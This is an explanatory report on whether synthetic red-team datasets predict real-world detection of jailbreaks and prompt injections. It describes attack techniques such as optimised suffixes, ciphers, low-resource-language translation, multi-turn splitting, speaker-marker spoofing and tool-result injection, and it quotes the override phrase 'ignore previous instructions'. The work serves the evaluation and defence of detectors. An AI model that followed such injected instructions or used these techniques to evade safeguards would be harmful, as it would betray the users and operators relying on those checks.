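# How well synthetic red-team datasets predict real-world attack detection

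## What a detection test is supposed to predict

Companies that run AI systems usually add safeguards, which are programs that inspect a system's inputs, outputs or actions and flag or block attacks. A jailbreak classifier looks for prompts written to make a model produce what its rules forbid. A prompt-injection detector looks for instructions that an attacker has hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from the user's task. Misuse monitors search conversations and accounts for signs of fraud, malware writing and other misuse. Network intrusion detectors, which are decades older, look for attacks in network traffic.

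Anyone who relies on a detector wants to know how many attacks it will catch and how often it will stop innocent users. Developers usually estimate this by running it on a labelled dataset of attacks and harmless examples. Most of the attacks in these datasets don't come from real incidents. Language models wrote them, programs assembled them from parts, or hired testers invented them. The safety team therefore has to infer how the detector will perform in future use from its score on the dataset, and that inference can go wrong in several ways.

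### Hits, misses and false alarms

Take a detector that a tester runs on 200 attacks and 1,800 harmless prompts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Harmless prompts | 36 | 1,764 | 1,800 |

The detection rate, or recall, is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 180 of 200, or 90%. The miss rate is the remaining 10%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless examples that it flags, here 36 of 1,800, or 2%. These harmless examples are called the benign baseline, and the false positive rate is hard to interpret without knowing what they contain. Precision, the share of flagged examples that are attacks, is 83%. But precision depends on how common attacks are in the test set. The tester set that share at 10%, and attacks are usually much rarer in real traffic.

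A detector usually gives each example a score and flags those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless prompts. To describe a detector without choosing a threshold, researchers report its AUC, the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless example, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The data in the table allow 360,000 such pairs, so an AUC of 0.98 would mean that the attack scored higher in 352,800 of them.

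AUC depends only on how a detector ranks prompts. Adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged, though this may push half the harmless prompts over a fixed threshold. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports both AUC and fixed-threshold performance for a classifier that reads the attention patterns inside a Llama model for signs of a harmful request. The classifier's AUC was 0.985 on held-out prompts from the dataset that supplied its training data, and 0.850 on WildJailbreak. With the threshold fixed, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate) fell much further, from 0.925 to 0.559. Part of the drop in F1 came from a different proportion of harmful prompts, which affects the score. When the data were reweighted so that harmful and harmless prompts counted equally, a threshold from the first dataset reached an F1 of 0.790 on WildJailbreak,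 close to the best possible 0.796. A threshold set from harmless prompts alone transferred less well, catching 3% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts, while one fitted to the new data would have caught 25%. A good AUC on new data therefore does not show that a detector will perform well there at a threshold that has already been set.

### Where the test attacks come from

Attack data for tests come from five main sources. One is models, which can generate attacks. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes how HarmBench pairs a fixed catalogue of harmful behaviours with automated red-teaming, in which programs attack a model to find its weaknesses. A second source is programs that recombine existing material. The testing system in *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) draws about 7,000 harmful prompts from sixteen older datasets and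 applies a range of attack transformations to them, so the same request appears in many disguised forms. For prompt injection, recombination often means pasting a known malicious string into an ordinary document.

Human testers, usually paid, can also stage attacks to a brief. They are more inventive than templates, but they have limited time and nothing to lose by failing. Researchers collect other attacks from public forums where users trade jailbreaks. People wrote these in earnest, but they post only the ones they are willing to give away. Finally, operators can take records of attacks from the logs of systems in use. These incident data most closely resemble the attacks a detector has to face, and they are scarce. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) knew of no large public corpus of real adversarial traffic and ranked building one above enlarging the existing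 benchmarks.

Constructed material is the norm in language-model testing generally. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks of language-model abilities and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About 43% reused items from earlier benchmarks, and 31% included items generated by a language model. Only 17% drew any of their items at random from a defined range of tasks, the one procedure that would make the average score an estimate of performance across that range.

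### Ecological validity

The standard complaint against a synthetic test is that it lacks ecological validity, a term psychologists have argued over for decades. Egon Brunswik, who studied perception, coined it in the 1940s with a narrow meaning. *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) explains that he meant the correlation between a cue that reaches the senses and a property of an object in the environment. For example, the size of an image on the retina is an imperfect cue to the size of the object, and its ecological validity measures how reliable it is. Brunswik's "lens model" places a set of such cues between the truth and a person's judgement. Each cue has one correlation with the truth, which is its ecological validity, and another with the judgement, which measures how much the person relies on it (Brunswik Society, 2025).

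Suppose the phrase "ignore previous instructions" appears in most of the attacks in a dataset and in none of the harmless examples. The phrase is then an excellent sign of an attack within the dataset, but it could be a poor one in real use, because attackers may know that it triggers filters and avoid it. In that case, a detector that relies on the phrase will be less accurate against real attacks, even though the detector itself has not changed.

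Brunswik used a separate term, representative design, for his method of making experiments generalise. An experimenter who samples people from a target population should also specify a target environment and then sample situations from it. Later writers treated the two ideas as one. When Ulric Neisser criticised laboratory memory research in 1978 for its word lists and artificial settings, he said it lacked ecological validity, meaning that it didn't resemble everyday life and so we were unlikely to learn about everyday life from it.

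Holleman and colleagues would rather drop the broad usage of "ecological validity". They found researchers applying the term to stimuli, tasks, settings, results and theories, mostly without defining it. They also quote Kenneth Hammond's objection that there is "no such thing" as a real world until someone gives it properties. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science criticizes the term's use as a "checkbox" for one's own work and a "cudgel" against other people's. By contrast, Kihlstrom (2021), in *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”*, argues that both meanings are legitimate because the ecological validity of an experiment's cues determines that of the experiment.

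Kihlstrom's link is close to the mechanism just described, in which a score carries over when the cues behind it are about as informative in use as they were in the test. Hammond's objection also applies to testing detectors, because a bank's customer-service bot and a coding assistant meet different attackers with different aims, and the term "real-world attacks" doesn't specify which attackers are meant.

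### Lifelike tests and predictive tests

Ecological validity now mostly means whether findings from a constructed test hold in the real setting of interest. It overlaps with three other concepts. Construct validity is whether the test measures what it is supposed to measure. External validity is broader than ecological validity and covers whether a result holds for other people, materials and settings, lifelike or not. Predictive validity is how closely test scores track a later, independently measured outcome, such as the share of confirmed attacks that a detector caught in its first six months.

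A test can lack construct validity however realistic its prompts are. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reviewed a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts meant to violate AI companies' usage policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts under political activities, the reviewers judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two plainly acceptable. A test that treated all ten as violations would wrongly penalize a detector for allowing the two acceptable prompts.

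A detection rate also depends on what counts as an attack. Luo and colleagues sent 100 disguised harmful requests to a Llama model, and 27 drew a harmful answer. Their filter, set to a nominal 5% false positive rate, blocked 4 of those 27 requests and 31 of the 73 that would have failed anyway. It therefore caught 35% of attacks if every harmful request counts as one, but only 15% if the term is limited to successful jailbreaks.

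Realism does not guarantee prediction. Kvavilashvili and Ellis (2004), in *Ecological validity and the real-life/laboratory controversy in memory research*, split ecological validity into representativeness (likeness to everyday life) and generalizability (whether the result holds there), and treat generalizability as more important. Their strongest evidence is Adolf Jost's 1897 finding that people learn lists of nonsense syllables better when they spread their practice over more days. Such lists are unlike everyday material, yet the effect reappeared with spelling lists and multiplication facts in classrooms, and with postal workers learning to type postcodes. Lifelike studies have sometimes done worse. Researchers who asked people to post a card or make a phone call on a set date during their normal lives could not control who used a reminder or who remembered and didn't bother.

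Banaji and Crowder (1989), in *The Bankruptcy of Everyday Memory*, had drawn the same distinction as a two-by-two grid, with one axis for whether the methods are lifelike and the other for whether the results generalise. They firmly preferred artificial methods wherever the results generalise. Kvavilashvili and Ellis are more cautious because few researchers had checked whether their findings held outside the laboratory, and without that check nobody knows which cell a study belongs in.

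Recent work on AI evaluation often measures only how closely test items resemble real use. Truong, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance*, define ecological validity as this resemblance and divide it into content realism and stylistic realism. They score both by converting prompts into vectors and measuring how far the generated prompts are from a few examples by real users. This is a sensible way to catch implausible test items, but it doesn't show whether a model's score on the realistic items is any closer to its performance in use. Clinical psychologists use separate terms for resemblance and prediction. *Utilizing Technology to Enhance the Ecological Validity of Cognitive and Functional Assessments* uses "verisimilitude" for a theoretical resemblance that people judge without empirical indicators, and defines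 ecological validity as a predictive relationship with behaviour outside the clinic.

### A detection rate is a weighted average

Even a detector that behaves identically in the test and in use can have two very different detection rates. The overall rate is an average over types of attack,

$$D = \sum_k w_k d_k,$$

where $d_k$ is the detection rate on type $k$ and $w_k$ is that type's share of all attacks. Say a detector catches 95% of attacks that follow a known template and 60% of attacks that someone has paraphrased. A test set that is 90% templated gives 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. If real attackers paraphrase 70% of the time, the rate in use is 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 60% = 70.5%. The miss rate has gone from 8.5% to 29.5%, about three and a half times as high, purely because the mix changed.

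The weights in a test set usually reflect how many templates the authors had and how many variants each template produced, rather than any measurement of attackers. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a red-team result has a definite meaning only relative to a stated threat model, which includes a probability distribution over the goals attackers pursue. Without such a model, a score of 91.5% is just an average over the examples in the test set.

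### From the test distribution to deployment

Let $Q$ be the distribution that the test attacks come from and $P$ the distribution of attacks in deployment. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out the conditions under which statistical theory supports inferring the expected score on $Q$ from a test score: the test data are independent of the model, the examples are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. These conditions don't involve $P$, so meeting them doesn't by itself support the same inference about attacks in deployment.

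Kaur shows how wide the gap can be, with an argument about harmful outputs that applies equally to missed attacks. Suppose a detector misses every attack in some region $A$, such as requests that an attacker has spread over several innocent-looking messages, and catches everything else. If $A$ makes up 0.1% of $Q$ and 90% of $P$, the same detector has an expected miss rate of 0.1% in the test and a miss rate of 90% in deployment. A bigger test drawn from $Q$ would not solve this problem. Zero misses in 520 independent trials would put a 95% upper bound of 0.57% on the miss rate under $Q$, and zero in 2,100 would lower the bound to 0.14%, but neither result limits the miss rate under $P$ without a further assumption relating the two distributions.

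One such assumption is that no attack is more than $c$ times as common in deployment as in the test. The deployment miss rate is then at most $c$ times the test miss rate. In the template example, paraphrased attacks are seven times as common in deployment as in the test, so a tester who knew only that ratio could conclude that the 8.5% miss rate would rise to at most 59.5%. The true figure was 29.5%. If the test omits a kind of attack that occurs in deployment, no finite $c$ exists and there is no bound. Another assumption is that the detector catches each type of attack at the same rate in both settings. Someone who knows the real mix of attacks can then reweight the test results to match it. Both assumptions are about deployment, so the evidence for them has to come from outside the test.

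Some evidence casts doubt on the link between synthetic test results and real-world detection. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from real chatbot users. The benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 for textual similarity to one another and under 0.06 for similarity to the user queries. As Kaur admits, this evidence is weaker than it looks because the queries were mostly ordinary use. An attack benchmark should differ from ordinary queries, and it could still resemble real attacks.

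$P$ is also hard to specify in principle. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that users' inputs depend on their own choices, the interface and the model's previous response, and that assuming a probability distribution does not ensure that future users' inputs will follow it. The paper concludes that a benchmark average cannot be defended as a guarantee if nobody can justify the assumed distribution.

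### Absolute rates and rankings

Some decisions can be made without a guarantee of how a detector will perform. To decide how many people to hire to review flags, or whether the remaining risk is tolerable, a team needs to know the actual rates of flags and missed attacks. Choosing between two detectors only requires knowing which is better, and detectors often keep the same ranking on different data even when their rates change greatly.

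The best-studied case is ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying photographs. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how researchers rebuilt its test set, following the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. Later comparisons with other image collections also found large drops and stable rankings. But photographs don't adapt to the classifier, and results for AI agents are more mixed. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) cites an analysis of six agent benchmarks in which rank correlations between benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. It also reports on a 2025 contest with 149 teams. In the planning track, rankings on the public and private tests correlated, but average scores were 11.3 points lower on the private test.

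If one detector beats another on every type of attack, it has the higher weighted average under any mix of those types. If each is better on some types, their ranking depends on the mix. A rival that catches 85% of both templated and paraphrased attacks would do worse on the test than the detector from the earlier example, which scores 91.5%. In use, the rival would do better, because the earlier detector's rate falls to 70.5%. The two perform equally when templated attacks make up about 71% of the total. Readers can work this out for themselves if testers publish detection rates by attack type, but not from a single overall rate.

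Ranking two scores also makes sense only if they measure the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study that reported an 89% success rate for one jailbreak method and 31% for another. The first method got 392 attempts at each request and the second got one. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance per attempt yields at least one success 98% of the time. Comparing a detector scored on single prompts with one scored on whole conversations creates the same problem, because one flag anywhere in a conversation counts as a catch.

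Labelling errors can produce a ranking where no real difference exists. In another of their examples, attacks succeed against two systems exactly half the time, and an automated judge is 80% accurate on both. But the judge's errors lean towards counting failed attacks as successes on one system and towards missing successful attacks on the other, so the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. The same problem would affect a comparison of detectors if such a judge decided which attacks succeeded, and collecting more attacks would only make the spurious difference look more certain.

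## How synthetic and recombined attack datasets are made

The builders of a test set usually choose a list of harmful goals, combine each goal with a tactic, generate variants, run these against a target model, keep the ones that succeed, label them and remove duplicates. Each step changes how common each kind of attack is in the data, often unintentionally.

### Goals, tactics and variants

An attack prompt usually has two parts. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) calls them the payload, which is what the attacker wants done, and the trigger, which is the technique that persuades the model to do it. If an attacker puts a request for malware inside a role-playing story, the request is the payload and the story is the trigger.

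Builders often take their payloads from a list such as AdvBench, which has 520 harmful requests, or HarmBench, which has 400. These lists tend to contain goals that fit in a sentence and look harmful on their face. They tend to leave out actions that are harmful only in context, such as scanning a network that belongs to someone else. Even when experts select the prompts, whether a request is harmful can depend on who is asking. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of detectors, used short attack prompts that cybersecurity specialists had selected and labelled. One example is a question about how to carry out an SQL injection, a common attack on databases, and a student might ask the same thing.

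Dataset builders can choose from many published triggers, which *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) surveys. People write some jailbreaks by hand. Optimisation programs such as GCG search for a suffix, usually unreadable, that makes a harmful answer more likely. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the attack prompt after each reply from the target. Attackers can also put a request into a cipher, translate it into a language where the target's safety training is weaker, such as Zulu, or spread it over several turns. Researchers have studied single prompts much more than conversations, so a dataset built from published methods will probably contain too few multi-turn attacks. It may also contain too many optimised suffixes, since few people who misuse a chatbot are likely to run an optimiser.

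Language models can then multiply the examples with little effort, though mostly within patterns that somebody has already found. Kramár and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro once to rewrite each of their short attacks as a narrative, after finding that a more complicated system modelled on PAIR did not do significantly better. The resulting dataset tests one kind of disguise. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) got more variety by having GPT-5.4 sort successful human attacks into twelve families of technique and write 500 new prompts from them. Of these, 90 worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on GPT-5.2.

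### Keeping the attacks that work

Dataset builders have good reason to test candidate prompts on a model and discard the ones that fail, because many prompts that look like attacks would never harm anyone, and rewriting a prompt can remove the harmful request altogether. Kramár and colleagues guarded against this by having an automated rater check that the model's response to each rewritten prompt was harmful.

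When a dataset keeps only the attacks that succeed against a target model, the mix of attacks depends on that model. Suppose half of the candidates are blunt commands and half are disguised as ordinary work. A weak model follows 40% of the blunt ones and 10% of the disguised ones, so 80% of the attacks kept are blunt. A stronger model follows 2% and 8%, so only 20% are blunt. A detector that catches 95% of blunt attacks and 60% of disguised ones would score 88% on the first set and 67% on the second, even though both sets came from the same candidates.

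Abdelnabi and colleagues saw this kind of difference between targets in a public contest to hijack an email assistant. Direct instructions worked on Phi-3, a small open-weight model, but only messages that seemed to fit the user's task worked on GPT-4o-mini. The leading teams also made heavy use of the special markers that separate speakers in a model's input, to make their text look like a new request from the user. This trick depends on the target's input format and fails if the defender strips out the markers, as the organisers did in the contest's second phase.

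Keeping only successful attacks can also raise the measured detection rate. In the first phase, the assistant called its email tool in about 34,000 of the 183,000 attempts that a detector had flagged (19%) and in 7,200 of the 180,000 unflagged attempts (4%). Detectors therefore flagged about half of all attempts but 83% of those that triggered the tool. Abdelnabi and colleagues see a trade-off, since wording that evades a detector is also less likely to manipulate the model. The figures are only rough evidence for this, because some unflagged attempts faced no detector and some messages were probes rather than attacks. For a tester who cares only about attacks that would have worked, 83% is the better figure, provided the deployed model is about as easy to manipulate as the contest's models were.

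### Labels and duplicates

The dataset's builders then have to decide which examples are attacks. In the email contest, a tool call was enough to label some prompts, and a language model labelled most of the rest as injections, non-injections or unclear. The unclear share was 17% in the first phase and 43% in the second, when the defences were stronger and contestants had to be subtler. Social engineering was often labelled unclear because it reads like normal correspondence. A builder who discards unclear cases to get clean labels will therefore lose many of the attacks that are hardest to recognise. Abdelnabi and colleagues checked 200 labels by hand and agreed with 198. The other two were very indirect attacks that the model had missed.

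The labelling model's instructions also affect which attacks are counted as successful. *BIPIA*, a prompt-injection benchmark, needs a judge to decide whether an attack influenced the answer. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) uses a Llama model for this and tells it to count any influence as success and to lean towards "true" when uncertain. This is a cautious way to measure a defence, but using it to filter a dataset would let in failed attacks.

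Once duplicates are removed from a dataset, the detection rate measures the share of distinct prompts caught, which can differ greatly from the share of attempts caught. If a thousand people copy one jailbreak from a forum, a deduplicated dataset counts it once, the same as an attack that one person tried. The email contest received 461,640 submissions, of which 208,095 were distinct.

Exact matching also leaves near-copies in place. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 datasets totaling 105,000 prompts and found that 10.5% were exact duplicates across datasets, none of them malicious. Texts from the same dataset were more alike (average similarity 0.635) than texts from different datasets (0.545).

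### Recombined attacks

The simplest way to recombine attacks is to apply each jailbreak in a set to each harmful prompt. Kramár and colleagues did this with the harmful prompts in their test set of short attacks, treating published jailbreaks as functions that turn one string into another. This easily produces a large dataset, but the number of prompts overstates how much evidence it contains.

Take 100 goals in each of 20 templates, which makes 2,000 prompts. Suppose the detector reacts only to the template, and recognises 18 of the 20. It scores 90%. Treating the prompts as independent gives a 95% margin of error of

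$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{2000}} \approx 1.3\%,$$

but the test has really sampled 20 templates, and with 20 in place of 2,000 the margin is about 13%. Adding more goals wouldn't help. Abdelnabi and colleagues count just two underlying attack templates behind the 84 test cases in WASP, a benchmark for web agents. A grid also gives every pairing equal weight, whereas an attacker would pick a story that suits the request.

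For prompt injection, Yi, Kiciman and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, built BIPIA from harmless host documents (emails, news articles, tables and programming questions). They wrote 250 malicious instructions, five for each of 50 attack types, and inserted them at the beginning, middle or end of the host documents. The email part of the test set has 11,250 prompts, made by combining 50 emails with 75 instructions at 3 positions. All 86,250 test prompts come from 400 host documents and 125 instructions.

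InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark with 1,054 cases, puts the attack in the result of a tool call. According to Fomin, the model receives a system message, a harmless user request, a tool call already filled in on the assistant's behalf, and the tool's reply, which contains the attacker's instruction. In one example, the user asks about a laptop, and the field that should describe the product instead contains a polite request to email the user's search history to someone.

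To create attacks inside very long inputs, Kramár and colleagues placed short harmful requests before or after a large body of code, or just before its last section. They built long harmless prompts in a similar way, combining real coding requests with related code. These harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Because both classes were made in much the same way, length alone doesn't distinguish the attacks. Many recombined datasets lack this precaution. For instance, all of InjecAgent's cases are attacks, as are 95% of the BIPIA prompts in Fomin's collection.

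These methods leave a visible join between the inserted text and the original document. The topic may change abruptly, a news report may turn into a command, or a product description may switch to the user's voice. The dataset's builder also chooses where the join falls. Yi and colleagues found that instructions worked best at the end of a document, so a real attacker with a choice would probably not spread them evenly across the start, middle and end. Position may affect detection less, however. *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (2025) inserted instructions at all three positions in encyclopedia and news text, and its detector's accuracy varied by less than half a percentage point.

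Real attacks have a join when the attacker can add only a little to someone else's material, such as a comment on a web page. But someone who sends an email controls all of it. One successful entry in the email contest was a chatty note from a supposed colleague, who asked whether the confirmation email had gone out, mentioned an angry boss and promised pizza and beer. The whole message was the attack, so it had no join. Dataset builders can't produce this kind of text by pasting a command into a finished document.

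### Games and contests

Games avoid many of these problems because people write the attacks and adjust them after each failure. In Gandalf, an online game by the security company Lakera, players try to extract a password from a language model. Each level adds a defence, such as a filter for certain words or a second model that checks the conversation. Pfister and colleagues ran a randomised version for five weeks in late 2024 and collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players. Another Lakera game, Mosscap, produced about 224,000 attempts across eight difficulty levels. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) reports more than 563,000 attacks from a third game, Tensor Trust.

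A password gives the game an objective test of success, because the player either enters it correctly or doesn't, and no judge has to guess at anyone's intentions. But it also gives every attack the same narrow goal, and Pfister and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what they can conclude about other applications. Spelling a secret backwards to get past a word filter is a good tactic in Gandalf, but it would be of little use to someone who wants a model to write a phishing email. In Fomin's collection, all the Gandalf and Mosscap attacks also come with the same system prompt, which tells the model to protect a secret password.

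The LLMail-Inject contest came closer to an actual product. Over two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants sent emails to a simulated assistant. At the harder levels, the attacker's email had to turn up in a search of the mailbox, get past any detector, and make the assistant call a tool with the right recipient and content. Fewer than 1% of first-phase submissions met all these conditions. The participants were fairly inventive. When Abdelnabi and colleagues sorted the 208,095 prompts into 500 clusters, the largest held only about 3,000.

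The setting was still artificial. The mailbox contained invented emails, and in most levels the goal was to send the word "confirmation" to a fixed address. This may have made the attacks harder to detect than real ones, since a criminal would usually want something more suspicious. Participants also had help that real attackers can rarely count on. The organisers told them which defences they faced and which steps each email had passed, and did not penalise failure.

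Prizes and leaderboards also shape the data. The scoring rewarded teams for solving levels early and for solving difficult ones, so teams worked repeatedly on particular levels and then reused their successful methods on others. In the second phase, the organisers blocked paraphrases of earlier attacks, which forced teams to find new ones. This helps explore what attacks are possible, but it makes the collection less like ordinary crime, where attackers have good reason to reuse a method that still works.

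### Reflection AI's pipeline

In late 2026, the AI developer Reflection AI described a pipeline that automates most of this work. Alfano, Stein and colleagues built it to train and test a detector for people who misuse the company's Beam model for hacking (*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, 2026).

The pipeline starts from seeds, each with an objective and a description of the world the model will work in. That world may be a simple software project or a power plant's server connected to several others. Some seeds come from two outside suppliers, Handshake and Gray Swan. The researchers generated others to cover the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of methods used by intruders, and HackTricks, an online hacking guide. They treat writing patches as always harmless, stealing credentials as always harmful, and penetration testing (a staged break-in to find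 weaknesses) as harmless or harmful depending on its purpose. Starting from catalogues gives broad coverage of known techniques but doesn't show how often criminals use each one.

A second AI agent then plays the attacker. It watches Beam or another target model work and decides when to step in. It can send a message, let the target continue, restart it, or change the developer's instructions. It can also replace the result of a tool call before the target sees it, or backtrack to an earlier point and try something else. Its prompt lists attack tactics to encourage variety. On 100 harmful objectives with Beam as the target, this agent succeeded on 84% within 256 queries per objective, compared with 54% for PAIR. The full pipeline uses both this agent and PAIR, along with five persuasion strategies and a method that samples many versions of a prompt.

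Because the attacking agent can backtrack, each saved conversation follows a single path and leaves out the abandoned branches, even though the agent remembers what it tried on them. A company's logs of a human attacker would normally include the failed attempts. Editing tool results is realistic for attackers who run an agent on their own computer, but they usually can't do it on a server they are trying to break into.

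The target's tools run either in an isolated container, where commands have real effects, or in a simulation, where a language model generates the responses. Simulation is cheaper and can represent systems that are impractical to build for a test, such as a power plant. In long sessions, though, the simulated responses can contradict earlier events.

Finally, a language-model judge labels the conversations. It divides each conversation into passages containing individual requests, actions or explanations, then answers a fixed series of policy questions about each passage, taking earlier passages into account. If an answer is uncertain, the judge answers more specific questions or follows both branches. A passage gets a label only if every branch leads to the same verdict. The seed's objective doesn't decide the label, so when the target refuses a harmful request, the request is labelled harmful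 and the refusal harmless.

The finished corpus also includes material from outside the red-teaming campaign.

| Source of conversations | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment data | 27,994 | 3,277 |
| Automated red-teaming | 17,212 | 2,145 |
| Handshake and Gray Swan | 7,181 | 860 |

The training conversations contain just over a million labelled passages, 22% of them harmful. Alfano and colleagues kept each group of related conversations together when they divided the data, so that variants of one scenario would not appear in both the training and test sets. The 2,145 red-teaming conversations in the test set come from only 290 of these groups, so they cover far fewer independent scenarios than there are conversations.

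### When models write and judge the data

The same judging procedure labelled all of Reflection AI's training and test data, including the deployment data. If the judge consistently misses some kind of attack, a detector trained on its labels will tend to miss it too, and the test will not count this as an error.

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 real attacks, and the judge recognises 800 of them. The detector catches 720 of those 800, and 40 of the 200 that the judge missed. Its true detection rate is 76%, but the test reports 720 out of 800, or 90%. In general, if the judge recognises a share $a$ of attacks, and the detector catches a share $d_1$ of those and $d_0$ of the rest, the test overstates the detection rate by

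$$(1-a)(d_1-d_0).$$

In the example, that is 0.2 × 0.7, or 14 percentage points. If the detector did equally well on both groups, the judge's misses would not bias the detection rate. The bias arises when the judge and the detector tend to miss the same attacks, which is more likely when related models write, label and detect the attacks. The attacks that the judge missed are also labeled harmless, so the detector's 40 correct catches among them count as false alarms.

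Alfano and colleagues found signs of such false alarms. They read passages that the detector had flagged but the judge had labelled harmless, in conversations that were harmful elsewhere, and many of these passages appeared to be harmful. The rule that every branch must agree gave little protection, because the judge could be consistently wrong and the rule left fewer than one in a thousand test passages without a label.

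However, a model isn't automatically better at detecting its own attacks. Kramár and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro as a detector, and it missed 34% of the narrative attacks it had written, compared with 16% of the plain ones. Using the same model in both roles is a reason to check the labels, but it doesn't show the direction of any error.

People can check a sample of the passages, but if they read only those on which the judge and the detector disagree, they will not find the attacks that both missed. To estimate how many such attacks there are, they have to read a random sample of the passages that both passed as harmless.

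## Cues that identify the dataset instead of the attack

A single collection rarely has enough variety to train a detector, so researchers usually pool several attack datasets and add harmless prompts from other sources. The detector can then separate attacks from harmless prompts by what makes a prompt an attack, or by signs of which collection it came from. There are many such signs, including the shared system prompt in the Mosscap attacks and the email format of the LLMail-Inject attacks. These are construction artifacts, features that result from how a dataset was made. They can raise a detector's test score without helping it detect attacks from elsewhere, a problem that also affects simulated network traffic.

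### What the source alone gives away

Artifacts do the most damage when a dataset contains only attacks or only harmless prompts, because a classifier can then infer the label from the dataset alone. This is common in public data. Of Fomin's 18 datasets, which become 17 because he counts the Gandalf and Mosscap attacks as one, six contain only attacks, five contain only harmless prompts, and six contain both. Among the mixed datasets, BIPIA and WildJailbreak are more than 90% attacks.

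The class shares that Fomin reports for each dataset are enough to calculate how well a prompt's source alone predicts its label. A classifier given only the source would be right about 90% of the time if it always predicted that dataset's more common label. If it instead scored each prompt by the share of attacks in its dataset, its AUC would be about 0.97. An AUC of 0.99 on pooled data like this is therefore weak evidence that a detector has learned to recognise attacks.

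A real detector isn't given a prompt's source dataset, but it can usually infer it. Fomin trained a classifier on signals inside a Llama model to identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with a baseline of 5.6%. Computer vision researchers had already found something similar with photographs. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), four of five neural networks identified an image's source dataset with more than 80% accuracy, and even very small networks did well. According to *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026), this kind of test is now a widely used measure of dataset bias, including for language data.

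### Leaving out a whole dataset

Fomin's detectors are probes, which means they classify prompts using a language model's activations. These are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Fomin recorded the activations at the end of the user's message in each prompt and trained a logistic regression on them to separate attacks from harmless prompts. The regression multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results.

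The usual way to test such a probe is five-fold cross-validation. The researcher splits the pooled prompts at random into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. Since every dataset contributes prompts to both training and testing, a probe that has learned to recognise the datasets will do well. Fomin instead left out one entire dataset at a time. With datasets $D_1, \ldots, D_K$ making up the collection $\mathcal{D}$, the score for dataset $i$ is

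$$\text{LODO}_i = \text{Metric}\left(f_{\mathcal{D} \setminus D_i},\, D_i\right),$$

where $f_{\mathcal{D} \setminus D_i}$ is the probe trained on everything except $D_i$, and the metric may be accuracy or another measure. LODO stands for "leave one dataset out". Machine-learning researchers had long used the same procedure to test whether models generalise to new domains, but they had not adopted it for detecting attacks on language models.

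Fomin ran both tests on probes for four language models.

| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

He puts the drops at 8.0 to 16.5 points. For the Llama probe, the chance that a random harmless prompt scores higher than a random attack rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. The official test sets that come with some datasets did not reveal this drop. The Llama probe's AUC on them was 0.997, because their prompts come from the same sources as the training prompts.

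Among the six datasets with official test sets, the drop in accuracy ranged from about 1 to 25 points. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on a mixed dataset called jayavibhav, from 99.5% to 79.4% on Mosscap, and from 97.9% to 96.7% on safeguard. The comparison is slightly uneven because Fomin capped most datasets at 10,000 prompts for the leave-one-out test but did not cap the official test sets.

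Detection rates also varied widely between datasets of the same general kind. AdvBench and HarmBench are both lists of harmful requests, but the Llama probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and only 42.8% of HarmBench when tested on each without having trained on it. Taking the probe's reading a few tokens later would have raised detection on HarmBench to 65% but lowered it on LLMail-Inject from 71% to 29%. On InjecAgent, the probe for Llama caught 98.9% of attacks and the probe for the smaller Qwen model caught none. False positive rates also varied between the harmless sources. An average over all the datasets would therefore be a poor predictor of results on any one of them, and probably on a new one.

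Datasets with a single class make it easy for a classifier to infer the label from the source, but they don't account for the whole gap. When Fomin considered only mixed datasets and excluded BIPIA, the weighted gap was still 12.5 points. A mixed dataset can also have artifacts, for example if its attacks and harmless prompts came from different places.

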